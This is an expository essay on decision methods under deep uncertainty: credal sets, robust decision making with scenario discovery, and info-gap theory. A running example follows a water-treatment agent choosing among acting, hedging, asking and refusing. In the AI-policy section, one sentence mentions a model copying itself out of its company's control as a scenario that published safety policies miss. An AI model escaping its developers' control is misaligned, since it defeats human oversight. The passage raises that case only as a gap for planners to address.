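Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Someone with a single probability will always take at least one, because Bet A is attractive when the probability of $H$ is below 60% and Bet B is attractive when it is above 40%. If your probability is instead the whole range from 10% to 80%, Bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Maximality permits you to turn down each bet, so you may turn down both and miss the guaranteed $5.

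Elga considers several solutions. You could bet according to the middle of the range, 45%, but if the evidence is too vague to justify an exact probability, it would be odd for it to justify an exact price for a bet. You could narrow the range after each choice so that later choices fit earlier ones, but then putting on a raincoat would make you more confident of rain, although you had learned nothing about the weather. Or you could plan to take Bet B whenever you have turned down Bet A. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money faces the same consequences from Bet B whether or not Bet A came first, so turning down Bet A cannot affect whether it is rational to take Bet B.

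Isaac Levi, one of the main advocates of credal sets, accepted that a rational person might turn down both bets. He did not think the person had to use the same distribution for both decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga did not fully establish his conclusion. Other philosophers object that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong.

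Elga later conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that his argument fails against the worst-case rule if the agent looks ahead. Suppose the probability of $H$ could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the agent takes Bet A, it will also take Bet B, because the pair guarantees $5 while Bet A alone could lose $10. If it turns down Bet A, it will turn down Bet B too and end with nothing. The agent foresees this and takes both bets, since $5 is better than nothing.

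Elga notes that the same rule also sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, which is a problem for a system that can ask questions. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins $6 on heads and loses $4 on tails, for an expected gain of $1. Someone also draws a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls, and offers to tell the agent whether the result was either heads with black or tails with white. If the answer is yes, the chance of heads becomes the chance of black, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the answer is no, it becomes the chance of white, which is just as uncertain. Either way the worst case is now a loss of $4, so the agent would turn down a bet it would have taken before, and it would pay up to $1 not to hear the answer.

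Elga's argument is about perfect rationality, but an AI agent's designers can accept less than that. They can have the agent evaluate whole plans instead of single steps, so that it doesn't pass up sure gains it can foresee. The aversion to information is more troubling in practice, because an agent might decline a free and honest answer just when its evidence is poor.

### Credal sets in machine learning

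Some researchers now build such sets into neural networks, an approach they call epistemic AI or imprecise probabilistic machine learning. These networks are one kind of second-order model, which represents uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Other second-order models put a probability distribution over the possible probabilities. If the agent averages over that distribution, it gets a single probability again and makes the same choice as before.

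Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, describe the common way to build a credal set, which is to collect the predictions of several models. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. If two networks at the works put the chance of a valve fault at 0 and 4%, a standard ensemble reports the average, 2%, while a credal method keeps 0 and 4% as the lower and upper probabilities. Chau and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by the gap between the two. They tested this measure by letting a program withhold its most uncertain answers, and it did better than established measures when there were so many possible answers that the established measures were hard to compute.

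*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) uses a different construction, the random-set neural network, which can assign belief to a group of answers without dividing it among them. One of its illustrations is a die with faces 1 and 2 covered. If the die is fair, a third of the throws will land on a covered face, and an observer can only report "1 or 2". From these reports alone, the chance of a 1 could be anywhere from 0 to 1/3. A network at the works could give 90% to deposits, 2% to a valve fault, and 8% to "one of these two". The chance of a fault would then lie between 2% and 10%, and the worst-case calculation would favor asking, with an expected loss of 4.0 against 10.0 for flushing.

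In one experiment, Manchingal gave such a network an image of a handwritten 3 and rotated it from −90 to 90 degrees. The network's uncertainty was low between −30 and 30 degrees and high beyond that. Uncertainty should rise as an image becomes stranger, and an agent could use that rise as a signal to ask. But uncertainty was measured as the entropy of a single distribution derived from the network's beliefs, so the result does not show how much the sets themselves contributed. The correct answer was also on the list at every angle, because rotating the image does not change which digit it shows.

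The sets cannot contain an answer that nobody listed. Ten possible answers can form 1,013 groups of two or more, but all of them are drawn from the same ten. Chau and colleagues define a credal set over a fixed space of outcomes, and every distribution in it gives that space a total probability of 1 and anything outside it a probability of zero. Designers can add a catch-all to the list, but they then have to choose an upper limit for its probability, as they did at the works.

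A credal set may still protect the agent indirectly. If a contaminant produced strange readings, the networks' probabilities for deposits and valve faults might differ so widely that the agent would ask or refuse, either of which would also be safe with a contaminant in the pipes. But if the readings looked like those of ordinary deposits, the networks might put the chance of a valve fault between 1% and 3%. The highest expected loss would then be 3.0 for flushing and 3.3 for asking, so the agent would flush even under the worst-case rule.

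## Robust decision making and scenario discovery

With a catch-all or a credal set, designers must quantify the unknown before the agent can choose. Robust decision making (RDM), which analysts at RAND developed for long-term public policy, postpones that step. Analysts start with a plan, run it through many simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They estimate how likely those conditions are only afterward, and a rough estimate is often enough.

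### Models that do not predict

RDM grew out of an argument about combat simulations. In April 1982 a British task force began a two-month voyage to the Falkland Islands, where Argentine troops had just landed. Everyone knew which forces each side had, so skeptics at RAND challenged colleagues who favored these models to use them to predict how the war would go. The modelers declined, saying the models were meant to provide insight. The skeptics wondered how useful that insight could be if nobody trusted the predictions.

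Steven Bankes, then at RAND, later answered them by distinguishing two uses of a model. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) applies this distinction to policy simulations built from language-model agents. A consolidative model gathers established knowledge into a single stand-in for the real system. In exploratory modeling, analysts assume that many different models are plausible, run them all, and map how the conclusions change. A consolidative model of the water-treatment works would need an accurate value for how far a faulty valve opens. In an exploratory analysis, analysts would test every position from nearly shut to fully open to find which ones make flushing a mistake. If nearly all of them do, nobody needs to know the exact position to decide against flushing.

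This reverses the usual order, in which experts first agree on a forecast and then look for the best plan under it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes two ways that order fails under deep uncertainty. Either the parties cannot agree on the assumptions and nothing happens, or they agree and the plan fails when events turn out differently. People who disagree about the future can still agree on a plan if it does well in all the futures they have in mind.

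### The steps of an RDM study

An RDM study begins by sorting the problem into four parts, abbreviated as XLRM. The table shows these parts for the works and for the method's standard teaching example, a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that Lempert (2025) still uses in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

| Part | Carbon study | Water-treatment works |
|---|---|---|
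| X: uncertainties outside the chooser's control | 30 inputs, including the future cost of clean energy and the damage from climate change | Cause of the alarm, water pressure, state of the valves |
| L: levers, or available actions | Carbon tax, technology subsidy | Flush, refuse, flush one line in ten, ask |
| R: relationships between actions and results | Simulation of producers choosing energy technologies | Simulation of pipes and valves |
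| M: measures of success | World economic output, greenhouse gas emissions | Loss |

The carbon study examined whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidize low-carbon technology. The analysts compared four plans: neither measure, the tax alone, the subsidy alone, and both. They defined the tax and the subsidy as rules that respond to events. The tax rises at a fixed annual rate but drops back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ends once the technology reaches a set market share, or if it fails to reach a minimum share by a deadline.

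The second step is simulation. The analysts accepted only combinations of inputs that reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000, and used a search program to pick 1,611 that differed as much as possible. Although all 1,611 fit the same history, their projected mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. The analysts then simulated every plan in each of these futures.

In the third step, vulnerability analysis, the analysts looked for the conditions under which each plan did well or badly. The tax alone and the combination consistently beat the other two plans, so the analysts concentrated on the tax and the combination. They measured regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for the future that occurs. The tax alone did best when climate damage was low and clean technology spread easily. The combination did best in the other futures, for instance when producers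 avoided a new technology because few others had tried it.

The analysts used probabilities again in the fourth step, when they compared trade-offs. They drew a graph with the probability of severe climate damage on one axis and the probability of slow-spreading technology on the other, and marked which plan had the better expected result at each point. The combination did better over the larger area, and by a wide margin, while the tax did only slightly better in the rest. Two politicians with quite different forecasts could therefore both find that the combination is better. At the works, the same graph has a single axis, the chance of a valve fault. The agent should flush below 3.3% and ask between 3.3% and 70%, so colleagues who put the chance at 5% and 50% would agree that it should ask.

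The fifth step is to design better plans, often by adding a rule for changing course when warning signs appear, and to test those plans too. The carbon analysts had examined only a few of their 30 inputs closely, so they used a search program to vary the others and look for a plausible future that would overturn their conclusion. The program ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

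### Worst-case loss and minimax regret

RDM has no single definition of a robust choice. Analysts choose a criterion as part of framing the problem, and different criteria can rank the same options differently. Two classic criteria need no probabilities at all. The worst-case criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald picks the option whose largest loss is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_s L(a,s)$$

Savage's minimax regret first subtracts the lowest loss that any option could have achieved in each state, and then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

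$$\min_a \max_s \Big[L(a,s) - \min_{a'} L(a',s)\Big]$$

At the works, the agent should flush if the problem is ordinary fouling, for a loss of 0, and refuse if it is the valve fault or the contaminant, for a loss of 10. These are the lowest possible losses in each case.

| Option | Worst-case loss | Regret: fouling | Regret: valve fault | Regret: contaminant | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
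| Act | 1000 | 0 | 90 | 990 | 990 |
| Hedge | 100 | 4 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Ask | 13 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Refuse | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The worst-case criterion selects refusing and minimax regret selects asking. Refusing is better than asking by 3 in the two dangerous states and worse by 7 in the harmless one, but the worst-case criterion ignores the harmless state. An agent that followed it would refuse at every alarm. Minimax regret avoids this because it counts missed opportunities as well as damage.

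The table includes the contaminant, which the agent's own model lacks. Without that state, the worst-case losses would be 100 for acting, 30 for hedging, 13 for asking and 10 for refusing, and the largest regrets would be 90, 20, 3 and 10. The worst-case criterion would still select refusing, and the regret criterion would still select asking. Both would therefore keep the agent from flushing with a contaminant in the pipes, which is an advantage over expected loss. This is partly luck, because the known valve fault also gives flushing a high loss. If the model's only entry were ordinary fouling, flushing would have a worst-case loss of zero and a regret of zero, and both criteria would select it.

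The protection also has a drawback, because neither criterion uses the probability of the valve fault. If long records showed one fault in a million alarms, flushing would have an expected loss of 0.0001 from that fault, and asking would still have a loss of about 3. An agent using minimax regret would ask anyway.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result of minimax regret. Suppose the agent could add a neutralizing chemical that works only if added immediately. Its loss is 0 with the contaminant, but 200 in the other two states because it corrodes the pipes. The chemical's largest regret is at least 190, so the agent will not use it. But the lowest achievable loss with the contaminant is now 0 instead of 10, which raises the largest regret of asking from 3 to 13. The largest regret of refusing stays at 10, so the agent would switch from asking to refusing.

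RDM analysts more often use a softer criterion, which selects the plan that meets a standard in the widest range of futures. If the standard at the works is a regret of no more than 5, asking meets it in all three states, refusing in two, and the other options only in the first. If the standard is a loss of no more than 10, refusing meets it in all three states, and each of the other options meets it only with ordinary fouling. The criterion is less sensitive to extreme cases, but somebody has to choose the standard. Counting futures also gives more weight to the kinds of futures the analysts sampled most, so a collection with many similar futures can tilt the result.

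### How scenario discovery works

A reader can see from a table where a plan fails across three states, but not across a thousand futures with a dozen inputs. Scenario discovery is the part of RDM that summarizes such a collection in a short description, such as "the plan fails when pressure is low and the valves are old". *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) emphasizes that the method works backward from bad results to the conditions that produce them, whereas traditional planners write a few stories about the future and then consider the consequences.

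Suppose the designers at the works want to test the plan of flushing at every alarm. They choose the inputs to vary, such as water pressure, months since the last valve inspection, thickness of deposits and temperature, and set a range for each. They then draw 1,000 combinations of values. A common method, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each input's range into 1,000 equal intervals and draws one value from each, so no part of any range is left out.

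Next they run the simulator on each combination and mark the failures, which here are futures in which flushing damages a valve, for a loss of 100. The plan fails in 120 of the 1,000 futures.

An algorithm then searches for a region where the failures cluster. The most widely used one is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It starts with a "box" that contains every future and repeatedly peels thin slices off the sides:

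1. For each input, PRIM considers removing the futures with the lowest values, and separately those with the highest. If the designers set the slice at 10%, each of these candidates contains 100 futures at the start.
2. It removes the slice that leaves the highest share of failures in the box. If the 100 futures with the highest pressure contain no failures, removing them leaves 120 failures among 900 futures, and the share rises from 12% to 13.3%.
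3. It repeats this on the smaller box until the box reaches a minimum size. At 10% a time, 21 peels reduce 1,000 futures to about 110.
4. It then tries pasting thin slices back on, in case an earlier peel went too far.

The method is "patient" because each peel removes so little that one poor choice does limited damage. Suppose the final box contains the futures in which pressure is below 3 bar and the last valve inspection was more than 14 months ago. It holds 110 futures, of which 90 are failures. Two numbers describe how good it is:

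$$\text{box coverage} = \frac{90}{120} = 75\% \qquad\qquad \text{box density} = \frac{90}{110} \approx 82\%$$

The box therefore contains three-quarters of all the failures, and about four in five of the futures inside it fail. Of the 890 futures outside the box, 30 fail, or 3.4%.

More peeling would usually raise the density and lower the coverage, because the box would lose some failures along with the harmless futures. A third aim is a description that people can understand, which favors few boxes and few inputs. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) notes that these aims conflict and that no all-purpose formula combines them. PRIM therefore produces a series of boxes from which a person picks one.

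Each side of a box limits a single input, so a box fits a diagonal boundary poorly. For example, if old valves fail at moderately low pressure and newer ones only at very low pressure, the true boundary is diagonal, and a box will either miss failures or include harmless futures. Ter Horst and colleagues tested an algorithm that draws slanted boundaries, but it did no better overall than PRIM or CART, an older method that splits the futures with a decision tree. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) reports that CART often has better coverage and density than PRIM. But it may need so many regions to achieve this that policymakers cannot use the result.

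### Scenario discovery on real data

*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the widely used software package EMA Workbench, works through the data that Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert used when they presented the method in 2010. The data come from a biofuels study with nine uncertain inputs and 882 simulated futures. The analysts had marked 89 of these futures, about one in ten, as cases of interest.

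| Box | Inputs limited | Futures inside | Cases of interest inside | Box coverage | Box density |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Smallest box PRIM found | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
| Box the analysts inspected | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Same box without its weakest limit | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |

The smallest box contains only cases of interest, but it misses almost half of them and needs six conditions. The final box needs three: the supply of biomass is low, the fallback source is expensive, and demand barely responds to price. The tutorial drops a fourth condition, on the cost of making fuel from plant fiber, because a statistical check gave about a 16% chance that PRIM had added it by accident. When the software repeated the search on ten resampled versions of the data, the three remaining conditions appeared every time, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on a few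 unusual futures.

The final box missed 21 of the bad futures, nearly a quarter, even though this published example was chosen to show how the method works. PRIM could not find a usable second box for those 21, so they had no simple description. CART divided the same data into eight regions. The best two together contained 83% of the bad futures, but only 57% of the futures in them were bad.

Governments have used RDM on much larger problems. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes how seven US states used it to find weaknesses in the management of the Colorado River and to plan responses. Torres Lahoz and colleagues used it at the scale of a city to study when planting vegetation in Copenhagen would fail to reduce stress, and found that plants helped less in dense, crowded places.

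### Turning a box into an abstention rule

The box at the works gives the agent a simple rule. If pressure is below 3 bar and the last valve inspection was more than 14 months ago, it asks the engineer, and otherwise it flushes. The designers need days or weeks to run and study the simulations, but the agent only has to check a gauge and a date. This partly addresses the worry that methods made for slow public decisions cannot work for a machine that has seconds to choose.

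In the 1,000 simulated futures, the agent would ask 110 times, for an answer rate of 89%. It would prevent 90 of the 120 failures and ask needlessly 20 times. If all the futures were equally likely, the average loss would fall from 12.0 to 4.23 per alarm.

That is a large improvement, but asking at every alarm would do very slightly better, with an average loss of 4.20, because 3.4% of the futures outside the box still fail and asking becomes worthwhile at a failure rate of 3.3%. If the designers widen the box to hold 170 futures with 110 failures, density drops to 65%, coverage rises to 92%, and the average loss falls to 2.61. A box used to explain a plan's weakness to a committee should be dense so that the explanation is accurate, but one used to decide when an agent asks should be much looser, because a needless question has a loss of 3 and a missed fault has a loss of 100.

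These averages are taken over futures that the designers spread evenly across the ranges they chose, so 12% of futures failing does not mean a 12% chance of failure. Low pressure, for example, may appear in a third of the simulations but occur on only two days a year. The box shows the conditions in which flushing is dangerous, and the designers need records of real alarms to estimate how often the works is in those conditions.

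An adaptive strategy also specifies what to watch and what to do when it changes. This idea in RDM comes from assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army after the Cold War. Planners list the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they proved false. For each assumption, they pick a signpost, an observable sign that the assumption is failing, and decide in advance how to respond. They may also act early to keep the assumption true.

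At the works, the plan to flush assumes that the valves are sound. The signposts are the pressure gauge and the inspection date, and if they place the agent inside the box, it should ask. The operators could also inspect the valves every year, which would keep the agent out of the box. Another useful signpost is how often flushing damages a valve outside the box. If the alarms resemble the simulated futures, this should happen about 3.4% of the time. If it happens 10% of the time, the simulator is wrong somewhere and the designers should revise it.

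This last signpost can reveal a cause that nobody listed, but only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for a loss of 100, but a single contaminant causes a loss of 1000. Mengesha warns that signposts decay into occasional check-ins if nobody keeps paying for data and analysts, that false alarms erode their credibility, and that missed alarms let harm build up unseen. Torres Lahoz and colleagues say that a plan that changes with its signposts is perhaps the most attractive response to deep uncertainty, but is often infeasible to design.

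### Proposals for AI policy

Governments and AI companies make decisions that resemble the slow public choices RDM was built for, and several recent proposals apply its ideas to them. There is little evidence that RDM works for these decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists it among the techniques available for deep uncertainty, but describes their suitability for the most advanced AI as largely untested.

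The proposals borrow signposts more than simulation. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises planners to prepare for a range of futures instead of debating the exact arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people). It recommends concrete triggers for reassessing plans. For example, planners who assume slow progress should revise their plans if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

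Mengesha starts from the safety policies that AI companies already publish, which contain triggers such as a test result that obliges the company to add safeguards. These triggers are internal, and each covers one type of hazard. They do not cover, for example, a model that copies itself out of the company's control but fails to improve itself further. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios, where companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file response plans in advance. Each plan would name a threshold, an action and the resources set aside for it. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act once its threshold was met.

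The registry would let outsiders find gaps and conflicts between plans before a crisis, which separate company policies cannot do. It would be much less systematic than scenario discovery, because a panel would choose the scenarios by judgment instead of searching thousands of simulated futures. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and recommends testing rules on simulated societies before adopting them. But a model of how companies, users and governments respond to a new rule is harder to check than a model of pipes and valves.

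### Futures the simulator cannot produce

The main objection to RDM is that it can explore only the futures allowed by the simulator people built and the ranges they chose. If the simulator of the works contains valves and deposits but no water chemistry, a million runs will not produce a contaminant. PRIM can still return a box with high coverage, because coverage is the share of simulated failures that fall inside the box. If a contaminant then enters the pipes on a day of normal pressure, conditions will be outside the box and the agent will flush.

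The carbon study has the same limit. Its analysts required that new technology spread no faster than the fastest rates on record. This kept fanciful futures out of the collection, but it also excluded any future in which a technology spread faster than ever before. Their later search for counterexamples was a serious test of the conclusion, but it used the same simulator.

Defenders reply that people keep adding to the list throughout the RDM process, which gives them good reasons to do so. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) assumes that experts and decisionmakers will be surprised, and recommends using several different models and involving the people whom a decision affects. An engineer, a chemist and a tanker driver would probably build three different simulators of the works, and a plan that succeeds in all three has passed a harder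 test than a plan that succeeds in only one.

Some techniques are designed to find possibilities that a model's builders missed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes two for a company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for its robots. In a "pre-mortem", the decisionmakers imagine that the decision has proved unsafe six months later and explain what they misjudged. In the other exercise, they imagine being a saboteur who wants the company to decide badly. Someone imagining how a saboteur could make a routine flush at the works do as much harm as possible would soon think of putting something in the water, which is close to what happened by accident at Lowermoor.

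Writing a plan out as a story can also expose its weaknesses. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for managing advanced AI fail when someone tries to describe a plausible course of events in which they make the world better. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten group crisis exercises with 119 officials, analysts and specialists about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI.

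These techniques make the list longer, but nobody can tell when it is complete. In their worked example, Barrett and colleagues record the worry that any evaluation may be inadequate "if our collective imagination has failed to specify the potential failure modes", and that the company would then have to decide while still unsure about safety. The exercises also work best when someone already knows about the missing possibility, as a water engineer knows about a contaminant, and they help less with possibilities that nobody has yet encountered.

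Designers can avoid part of the objection by varying the consequences of an action without specifying the cause. At the works, they could let the loss from flushing range from 0 to 1000 in the simulator. Minimax regret then selects asking over flushing whenever the top of the range is above 13, even if the valve fault is not on the list. The designers therefore don't have to estimate the loss precisely, as they had to with the catch-all.

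The drawback is that the agent asks at every alarm, including the harmless ones. Like the catch-all, the method favors caution only if the hidden danger lies in acting. If the designers also let the loss from waiting range up to 1000, the largest regret is 990 for flushing and 1000 for asking, which involves a delay. That difference is too small to justify flushing, so the choice depends on someone who knows whether standing or moving water is the greater danger at that plant.

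## Info-gap theory: how wrong can the model be before the choice fails?

RDM analysts spread their simulated futures across the whole range of each uncertain input. Info-gap analysts instead start from a single best estimate and work out how far the truth could lie from it before an option stops being good enough. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for decisions where nobody has reliable probabilities, and engineers, economists and conservation biologists have since used it. An "info-gap" is the difference between what people know and what they need to know to decide responsibly.

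### A beam with an uncertain load

*Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (Ben-Haim, 2020) introduces the theory with a beam supported at each end. The engineer has an estimate of the load but doesn't know how far off it may be. Suppose the beam is 4 meters long and the estimate is 1,000 newtons per meter. The bending moment, which measures how hard the load bends the beam, is then greatest in the middle, at 2,000 newton-meters. If the beam can withstand a moment of 5,000 newton-meters, it can carry up to 2,500 newtons per meter. The robustness of the design is 1,500 newtons per meter, the most by which the estimate can be too low without the beam failing.

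Every info-gap analysis has the same three parts:

1. A performance function gives the loss from an option for each possible value of the uncertain quantity. For the beam, this is the formula for the bending moment.
2. A critical requirement is the largest loss that the chooser can accept, such as 5,000 newton-meters.
3. An info-gap model is a family of sets that grow outward from the estimate.

Let $a$ be an option, $u$ the uncertain quantity and $\tilde{u}$ its estimate. $G(a,u)$ is the loss, and $G_c$ is the largest acceptable loss. The set $U(h)$ contains every value of $u$ within a distance $h$ of the estimate. When $h$ is zero, it contains only the estimate, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones. The number $h$ is the horizon of uncertainty, and nobody needs to know how large it really is. The robustness of an option is

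$$\hat{h}(a,G_c) = \max\Big\{h \ge 0 : \max_{u \in U(h)} G(a,u) \le G_c\Big\}$$

The inner maximum is the worst loss the option could have anywhere in $U(h)$. The outer maximum is the largest $h$ at which this worst loss is still acceptable. An option that fails even at the estimate has zero robustness.

Robust satisficing means choosing the option with the greatest robustness. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for meeting a requirement instead of looking for the best result.

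### Different requirements at the works

At the water-treatment works, the uncertain quantity is the chance of a valve fault, $p$. Its estimate is 0.02, and $U(h)$ contains every probability within $h$ of that. The performance function is the expected loss. For every option except refusing, the expected loss rises with $p$, so the worst case in $U(h)$ is always $p = 0.02 + h$. Acting meets the requirement as long as $100(0.02 + h) \le G_c$. Solving this for $h$, and doing the same for asking and hedging, gives

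$$\hat{h}_{\text{act}} = \frac{G_c}{100} - 0.02 \qquad \hat{h}_{\text{ask}} = \frac{G_c - 3.2}{10} \qquad \hat{h}_{\text{hedge}} = \frac{G_c - 4.52}{26}$$

Refusing has a loss of 10 whatever the chance of a fault. It therefore meets the requirement if the maximum acceptable loss is 10 or more, however wrong the estimate of that chance is, and never meets it if the maximum is lower.

| Option | Limit of 2.5 | Limit of 3.33 | Limit of 5 | Limit of 8 | Limit of 10 |
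|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Act | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Ask | fails | 0.013 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Hedge | fails | fails | 0.018 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Refuse | fails | fails | fails | fails | any error |

If the expected loss must stay under 2.5, only acting qualifies. Under a limit of 5, asking still passes if the true chance of a fault is 20%, while acting passes only up to 5%. The robustness curves of acting and asking cross at a limit of 3.33, where both tolerate an error of 0.013 in the estimated probability of a fault. An error of that size would put the true chance at 3.3%, above which asking has a lower expected loss than acting. With no engineer on call, the agent should act under limits between 2 and 5.4, hedge between 5.4 and 10, and refuse from 10 upward.

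The columns of the table use the same evidence and differ only in the requirement, which moves the agent from acting to asking to refusing. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) argues that the right choice under uncertainty generally depends on what the chooser needs. Sometimes the need is explicit, as when a regulator demands that a machine fail less than once in a million years. Nobody has set such a limit for the invented works, and the agent can't work one out from its sensor readings, so a person has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

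That person could easily get the opposite of what they want. An operator who is worried about safety may set a strict limit of 2.5, and the agent will then flush, because no other option has an expected loss that low. The choice is also fragile, since a fault rate of 2.6% would push the loss over the limit. A generous limit of 10 makes the agent refuse at every alarm. Asking would have a lower expected loss unless the chance of a fault were above 70%, but robust satisficing ignores how far an option's loss falls below the limit, and how far it exceeds the limit if the option fails.

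### Why the best forecast can be a poor guide

Ben-Haim's main argument against choosing the option with the best predicted result is that the prediction usually has no robustness. Acting has an expected loss of 2.0 at the estimate, which is why the usual rule selects it. But if the agent needs a loss of no more than 2.0, any fault rate above 2% makes the loss too high. To gain tolerance for error, the agent must accept a larger loss. Refusing is an exception because its predicted loss of 10 is also its worst. A footnote in Ben-Haim's *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* allows for such cases by limiting the claim to those where more uncertainty can always make the loss worse.

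*Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (Ben-Haim, 2020) analyzes a similar choice faced by animals looking for food. Suppose an animal expects to get 100 units of energy if it stays where it is. A richer patch should yield 130, but getting there uses 20, so the animal expects a net 110 from moving. If it needs 50 units to survive, staying is enough even if the yield is 50% below the estimate. Moving is enough only if the richer patch yields at least 70, which is 46% below the estimate. The animal should therefore stay. If it needed 80 units, it should move, because moving would tolerate a 23% shortfall and staying only 20%.

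Info-gap theory also defines the opportuneness of an option as the smallest $h$ at which an unusually good result becomes possible, so a lower number is better. Suppose the operators would consider an expected loss of 1 unusually good. Acting could achieve this if the estimate were too high by 0.01, because the chance of a fault would then be 1%. Asking always has an expected loss of at least 3, so it could not. A designer who cares about unusually good results therefore has a reason to prefer acting, but Ben-Haim thinks designers are usually right to look at robustness first.

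### When more robust also means more likely to succeed

An option's robustness is the size of the error it can tolerate, not the probability of that error. Ben-Haim's "proxy theorems" give conditions under which the more robust of two options is also more likely to meet the requirement. Under those conditions, an agent could choose the option more likely to succeed without knowing any probabilities.

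The main theorem applies when the loss depends on one uncertain number and either only rises or only falls as that number increases. If the sets also grow smoothly, robustness ranks two options in the same order as their probability of success if and only if the sets are "coherent" with the true probability distribution. Roughly, the way the sets grow around the estimate must carry some information about where the truth is likely to be. Ben-Haim shows that coherence is automatic when neither the sets nor the distribution depends on which option the agent picks.

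The works meets this condition, because the valve is equally likely to be faulty whatever the agent does. Under a limit of 5, acting succeeds if the true fault rate is at most 5%, and asking succeeds if it is at most 20%. Asking therefore succeeds whenever acting does, and in some other cases, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probability distribution over fault rates. But "success" here means that the expected loss at the true fault rate stays within the limit, which doesn't guarantee a good outcome for any particular alarm.

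Ranking options by robustness can favor the one more likely to fail when each option has its own source of error. Suppose the water company needs somebody at the works within 60 minutes. It expects a staff engineer to take 40 minutes and a contractor to take 30. The contractor can take 30 minutes longer than estimated and still arrive in time, while the engineer can take only 20 minutes longer, so sending the contractor is more robust. Suppose also that both arrival times follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 8 minutes for the engineer and 20 for the contractor. The engineer will then be late 0.6% of the time and the contractor 6.7% of the time, so the more robust option is about ten times as likely to fail.

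Expressing each error as a number of standard deviations solves the problem. The engineer then has a robustness of 2.5 and the contractor 1.5, which matches their chances of arriving in time. But anyone who knows both standard deviations already has much of what a probability model needs.

Ben-Haim accepts that greater robustness need not mean a greater chance of success, and cites Davidovitch's proof that a proxy theorem, which would link the two, requires very strict conditions. He suggests that competition can solve the problem of finding coherent sets. Animals or firms whose sets happen to be coherent survive more often, so learning or natural selection can favor such sets even if nobody knows the probability distribution. This might also work for an AI agent that handles thousands of similar alarms and learns how each one ended, but such an agent would also have enough data to estimate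 probabilities directly.

### Robust near the estimate, fragile elsewhere

The theory's fiercest critic is Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in operations research, the mathematical study of decisions. In late 2006, Sniedovich began a campaign to contain the theory's spread in Australia. Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, written as part of that campaign, calls info-gap a "voodoo decision theory" because it seems to turn a wild guess into a reliable decision. Under severe uncertainty the estimate may be no better than a rumor, and Sniedovich argues that a calculation built around such an estimate cannot be any more reliable.

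Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, makes the technical objection that the calculation starts at the estimate, moves outward, and stops at the first value where the option fails, without examining any values beyond it. Engineers have long used the same measure, called the "radius of stability", to study small disturbances around a value they know well. But under deep uncertainty, there is no reason to think the true value is near the estimate, so an option may do well in the neighborhood the calculation examines and badly almost everywhere else.

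Suppose the water pressure at the works could be anywhere from 0 to 12 bar, and the best estimate is 4. A gentle flush works between 2.5 and 5.5 bar, and a strong flush works at anything above 3. The gentle flush tolerates an error of 1.5 bar in either direction, so its robustness is 1.5. The strong flush fails if the pressure is more than 1 bar below the estimate, so its robustness is 1, and the info-gap rule favours the gentle flush. But the strong flush works across 9 bar of the 12-bar range, and the gentle flush across only 3. The gentle flush is a sensible choice if the estimate comes from a good gauge, but the strong flush is clearly better if someone guessed it. RDM analysts would discover this by testing the whole range.

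Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the analysis is not local. An info-gap model is a family of sets that usually has no outer limit except a physical or logical one, such as a probability of 1. The best guess influences the result, but nobody assumes it is correct, since the purpose of the calculation is to find out how wrong the guess can be before the choice fails.

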